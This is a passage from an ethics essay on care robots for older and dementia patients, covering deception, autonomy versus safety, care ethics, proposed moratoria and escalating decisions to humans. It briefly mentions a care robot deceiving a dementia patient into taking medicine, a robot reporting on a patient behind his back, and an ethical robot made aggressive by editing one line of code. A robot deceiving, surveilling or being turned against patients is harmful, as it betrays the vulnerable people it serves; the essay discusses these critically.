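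A single reminder might therefore be worthwhile, but the robot can't do much by persuasion. She will have forgotten its arguments by the next meal, and hearing every day that she is betraying her principles might only distress her. Tricking her would be easier. Formosa and Ryan mention a care robot that deceives a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine, and point out that such deception would make care robots less trustworthy. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 248 publications, some of which warn that lifelike robots are especially likely to deceive people with dementia. Instead of deceiving her, the robot could offer her a good imitation ham and tell her it is imitation, which might satisfy both her appetite and her principles.

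Handing the decision over works better here than in the other two cases. Nothing is urgent, the question will come up again at many lunches, and often a husband or child who knew her before the illness has the legal authority to decide. The robot can give the family evidence they lack, such as how often she has asked for meat (say, on eleven of the last fourteen days) and whether she seemed content afterwards. The relatives may disagree, but they only have to settle the matter once and revisit it if she changes.

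### What residents, relatives and staff say

Zhong and Schmiedel studied what people at one nursing home wanted from a robot that would find residents, remind them about therapy and walk them to the therapy room. Their 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In 30- to 45-minute interviews, people chose the three most important of 14 values for each of the robot's tasks and explained their choices. The researchers also held two focus groups, and in one, residents watched a real robot.

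All the groups agreed that a resident may refuse to go to therapy. Everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try to change the resident's mind first. One relative said that the robot "should motivate but not decide". A therapist said that staff always try at least twice to persuade a resident. The therapist thought it takes a human touch to tell whether a resident is still undecided or won't be persuaded, and doubted that a robot could pick up such nuances.

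Caregivers were stricter about residents returning to their rooms alone than about residents refusing therapy. Some residents wanted to go back alone, but one caregiver objected that certain residents can't judge the danger, so in this situation "safety comes first". The two positions are compatible because a resident who misses a therapy session can go to the next one, while a resident who breaks her hip may never walk again. Also, no one had questioned whether residents understood the risk of refusing therapy.

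An earlier study by Draper and Sorell, which Zhong and Schmiedel summarise, gave older people and their carers in several countries scenarios in which values conflicted. They too put autonomy first except where safety was at risk. Almost anything a frail person does alone carries some risk, so a robot that applied this exception literally would never let the father take a bath alone.

Professionals don't always agree either. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study in which Kim and colleagues asked about a robot that uses a bathroom camera to watch for falls, and an older person who wants it to stop filming. Medical staff gave more weight to the person's dignity and request, while caregivers thought watching was part of their duty. The designers then developed software that analyses the movement of the person's joints instead of storing camera data, which reduced the conflict without settling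 which group was right.

Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, surveyed many more people about less personal matters. In their August 2026 study, 298 healthcare workers (152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile) watched online videos of robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, measure vital signs or help people walk. They rated how ethical each robot's behaviour was on a seven-point scale. Average ratings ranged from 5.8 to 6.5, and were highest for robots that help people walk. These scores are high, but the videos showed ordinary functions, so we can't infer how the same workers would judge a robot that overruled a patient.

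In their written answers, many workers insisted that people must supervise the robots and that caregivers must remain responsible for decisions about patients' health. Participants in all three countries also doubted that robots were suitable for psychiatric or children's wards, where patients might not understand what the machine was and might be frightened by it. The same worry applies to many people with dementia.

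This evidence includes little from the people who use care robots. Londoño and colleagues surveyed no patients, and Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed five residents, all well enough to discuss their values for half an hour. Although staff and relatives may be right that a resident needs more persuading than she would like, they don't have to listen to it themselves.

### Care as a relationship

Residents in Zhong and Schmiedel's study also wanted the robot to ask how they were and to notice whether they felt like talking. These wishes concern how one person treats another more than who decides. Care ethics, which Carol Gilligan and Joan Tronto developed, studies this treatment and begins with particular relationships and needs instead of general rules.

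Van Wynsberghe based a method for designing care robots on care ethics. As Londoño and colleagues summarise her view, care is a moral practice between people rather than a set of tasks, so designers must consider how a robot affects relationships and responsibilities as well as how well it performs. Designers using her framework describe the setting, the practice, the people involved and the type of robot. They must then work out how four values appear in that practice: attentiveness, responsibility and competence from the carer, and reciprocity from the person receiving care.

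Suppose a nurse who brings the father his tablets every morning notices that he hasn't shaved and that his post is unopened. If a robot takes over the tablets, he may get them more punctually, but nobody will notice the post. A designer who followed van Wynsberghe would consider this loss before deciding what the robot should do if he refuses his tablets. The designer might have the robot do the laundry instead, so that the nurse has more time to talk to him.

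Reciprocity can also go wrong. One resident in Zhong and Schmiedel's study wanted to walk back alone so as not to "burden" the robot too much. People are evidently considerate towards a machine that can't get tired, and this might lead someone to go without help.

Care ethics also explains part of what is wrong with a robot that reports the father's fall behind his back. The daughter would learn about the fall, but he would begin to see the robot as her spy and might hide things from them both. A robot that encourages him to phone her does more for father and daughter. But not every relationship deserves this support. If the daughter were overbearing, the father might need a robot that kept her at a distance, so we would have to judge the relationship before we knew what to protect.

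It also matters what the robot would replace. Leineweber and colleagues found that most of the effects they catalogued could be good or bad depending on circumstances. A robot may reduce human contact, but one work they quote points out that in a pandemic the alternative to a robot's company is often no company. Losing the nurse's morning visit is a strong objection to the robot only if somebody would otherwise pay for the nurse.

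### Whether to build moral machines for care

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins go further and call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a nursing home is surrounded by vulnerable people, and its trainers make sure it is safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, advises a human operator, who makes the decision. They argue that if we worry a machine will hurt someone, we should fit a guard, as we do with lawnmowers, and that calling the machine "moral" only encourages people to believe it cares about them.

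Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster needs no ethics, but they describe three situations in which a safe machine is not enough. Someone may come to harm if the machine does nothing, as when a person falls into a river. One person's safety may conflict with another's. Or safety may conflict with a different value, as when a patient refuses his medicine. In these situations, they would have the machine make the moral judgement if leaving it to a human is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. Fossa similarly argues that fully automating a task that requires moral judgement when a person does it gives the machine a moral role.

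Conflicts between safety and autonomy are routine in care, so the dog is a poor comparison. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that a care robot should follow a simple rule, such as reminding the patient twice and then telling the nurse. That may well be the best policy, but like the curtain rule, it treats every patient the same way. The remaining dispute is whether the machine may depart from the rule when a patient is different.

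Adam Poulsen proposes giving caregiving and assistive machines some discretion within fixed limits. In his example, an impatient user can take control of a self-driving wheelchair, but it locks him out when he is about to hit something. Poulsen also reports a study with 102 participants that found a care robot acceptable when it adapted to each user's values. Fixed limits work best where a sensor can detect the danger, as when a wheelchair nears a wall. They are harder to apply to the father's promise, because no sensor can measure how close he is to breaking it.

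Winfield gives a more practical reason for caution. He and a colleague showed that someone could make an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing part of one line of its code. He also agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that machines with explicit moral reasoning are not inevitable. When he wrote, only a few laboratory prototypes existed, and he thought a ban on commercial development was premature because there was nothing yet to ban. Whether to ban it is now a more pressing question, because people can discuss moral problems with a language model on their phones, and a manufacturer could connect such a model to a robot.

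Formosa and Ryan's case is weaker for care robots than for driverless cars. A robot with a reluctant patient usually has time to consult someone, while a car about to crash does not. They also concede that designers should be especially careful with care robots. Families might use the robots as an excuse to neglect isolated old people, and carers who leave too many moral decisions to machines might lose the skill of making them. Their argument gives little reason to let a robot decide when a person is available to do so.

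### Reaching a person in time

Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that a machine should sometimes hand a decision over to a human. The Andersons think it should do so wherever experts disagree, and the healthcare workers in Londoño and colleagues' study wanted much the same. But handing decisions over depends on several things that can fail.

The robot first has to notice that there is a decision to hand over. A language model that does this well with written cases may still fail in a living room. If the father cheerfully says he doesn't feel like going out today, he may be tired, or he may be hiding a bad ankle from his daughter. The robot won't call anyone if it treats the remark only as a change of plan.

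A designer could make the robot more cautious by having it refer more questions to people, but they can answer only so many. Suppose a nursing home has forty residents, each with a robot that refers three questions a night to the nurse on duty. She would get 120 questions in a ten-hour shift, or one every five minutes, and would soon start approving whatever the robots suggested. Supervision also takes time that the machines were supposed to save. One of the healthcare workers pointed out that staff would still have to watch a robot that lifts patients into bed, and that it might be slower than doing the job by hand. Fossa similarly argues that few people would want a machine that freezes whenever a moral question arises.

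Whom a robot asks can partly determine the answer. The medical staff in Kim and colleagues' study would probably have been more willing than the caregivers to grant the request to stop filming if the bathroom robot had referred it to them. The father's robot might reach his son who lives nearby, his daughter who has a stake in the answer, or a nurse who has never met him. He should choose this person himself while he can, and he might choose different people for different matters. That person will need to hear the father's reasons as well as the robot's summary, or the robot's description will settle much of the question.

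Time pressure is less of a problem than the example of driverless cars suggests. The family can take weeks to decide about the ham sandwich. The decision about the father's secret can wait until his daughter next phones, and there is time for a short conversation before deciding about the wine. Emergencies require a quick response, but most of them are not very personal, since nearly anyone lying unconscious on the floor would want help.

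The exception is someone who would not want to be revived. Suppose the neighbour decided long ago, after a careful talk with his doctor, to refuse resuscitation, and his heart stops at three in the morning. The robot has a few minutes, his daughter is asleep with her phone switched off, and an ambulance crew that doesn't know about his decision will try to revive him. No one can think the matter through for him in that time, and a prediction from his old emails would be a poor basis for letting him die. He needs to have already recorded his decision in a form that the crew will accept. The robot should still call the ambulance, because it may be wrong about what has happened to him, and show the crew his signed refusal when they arrive.
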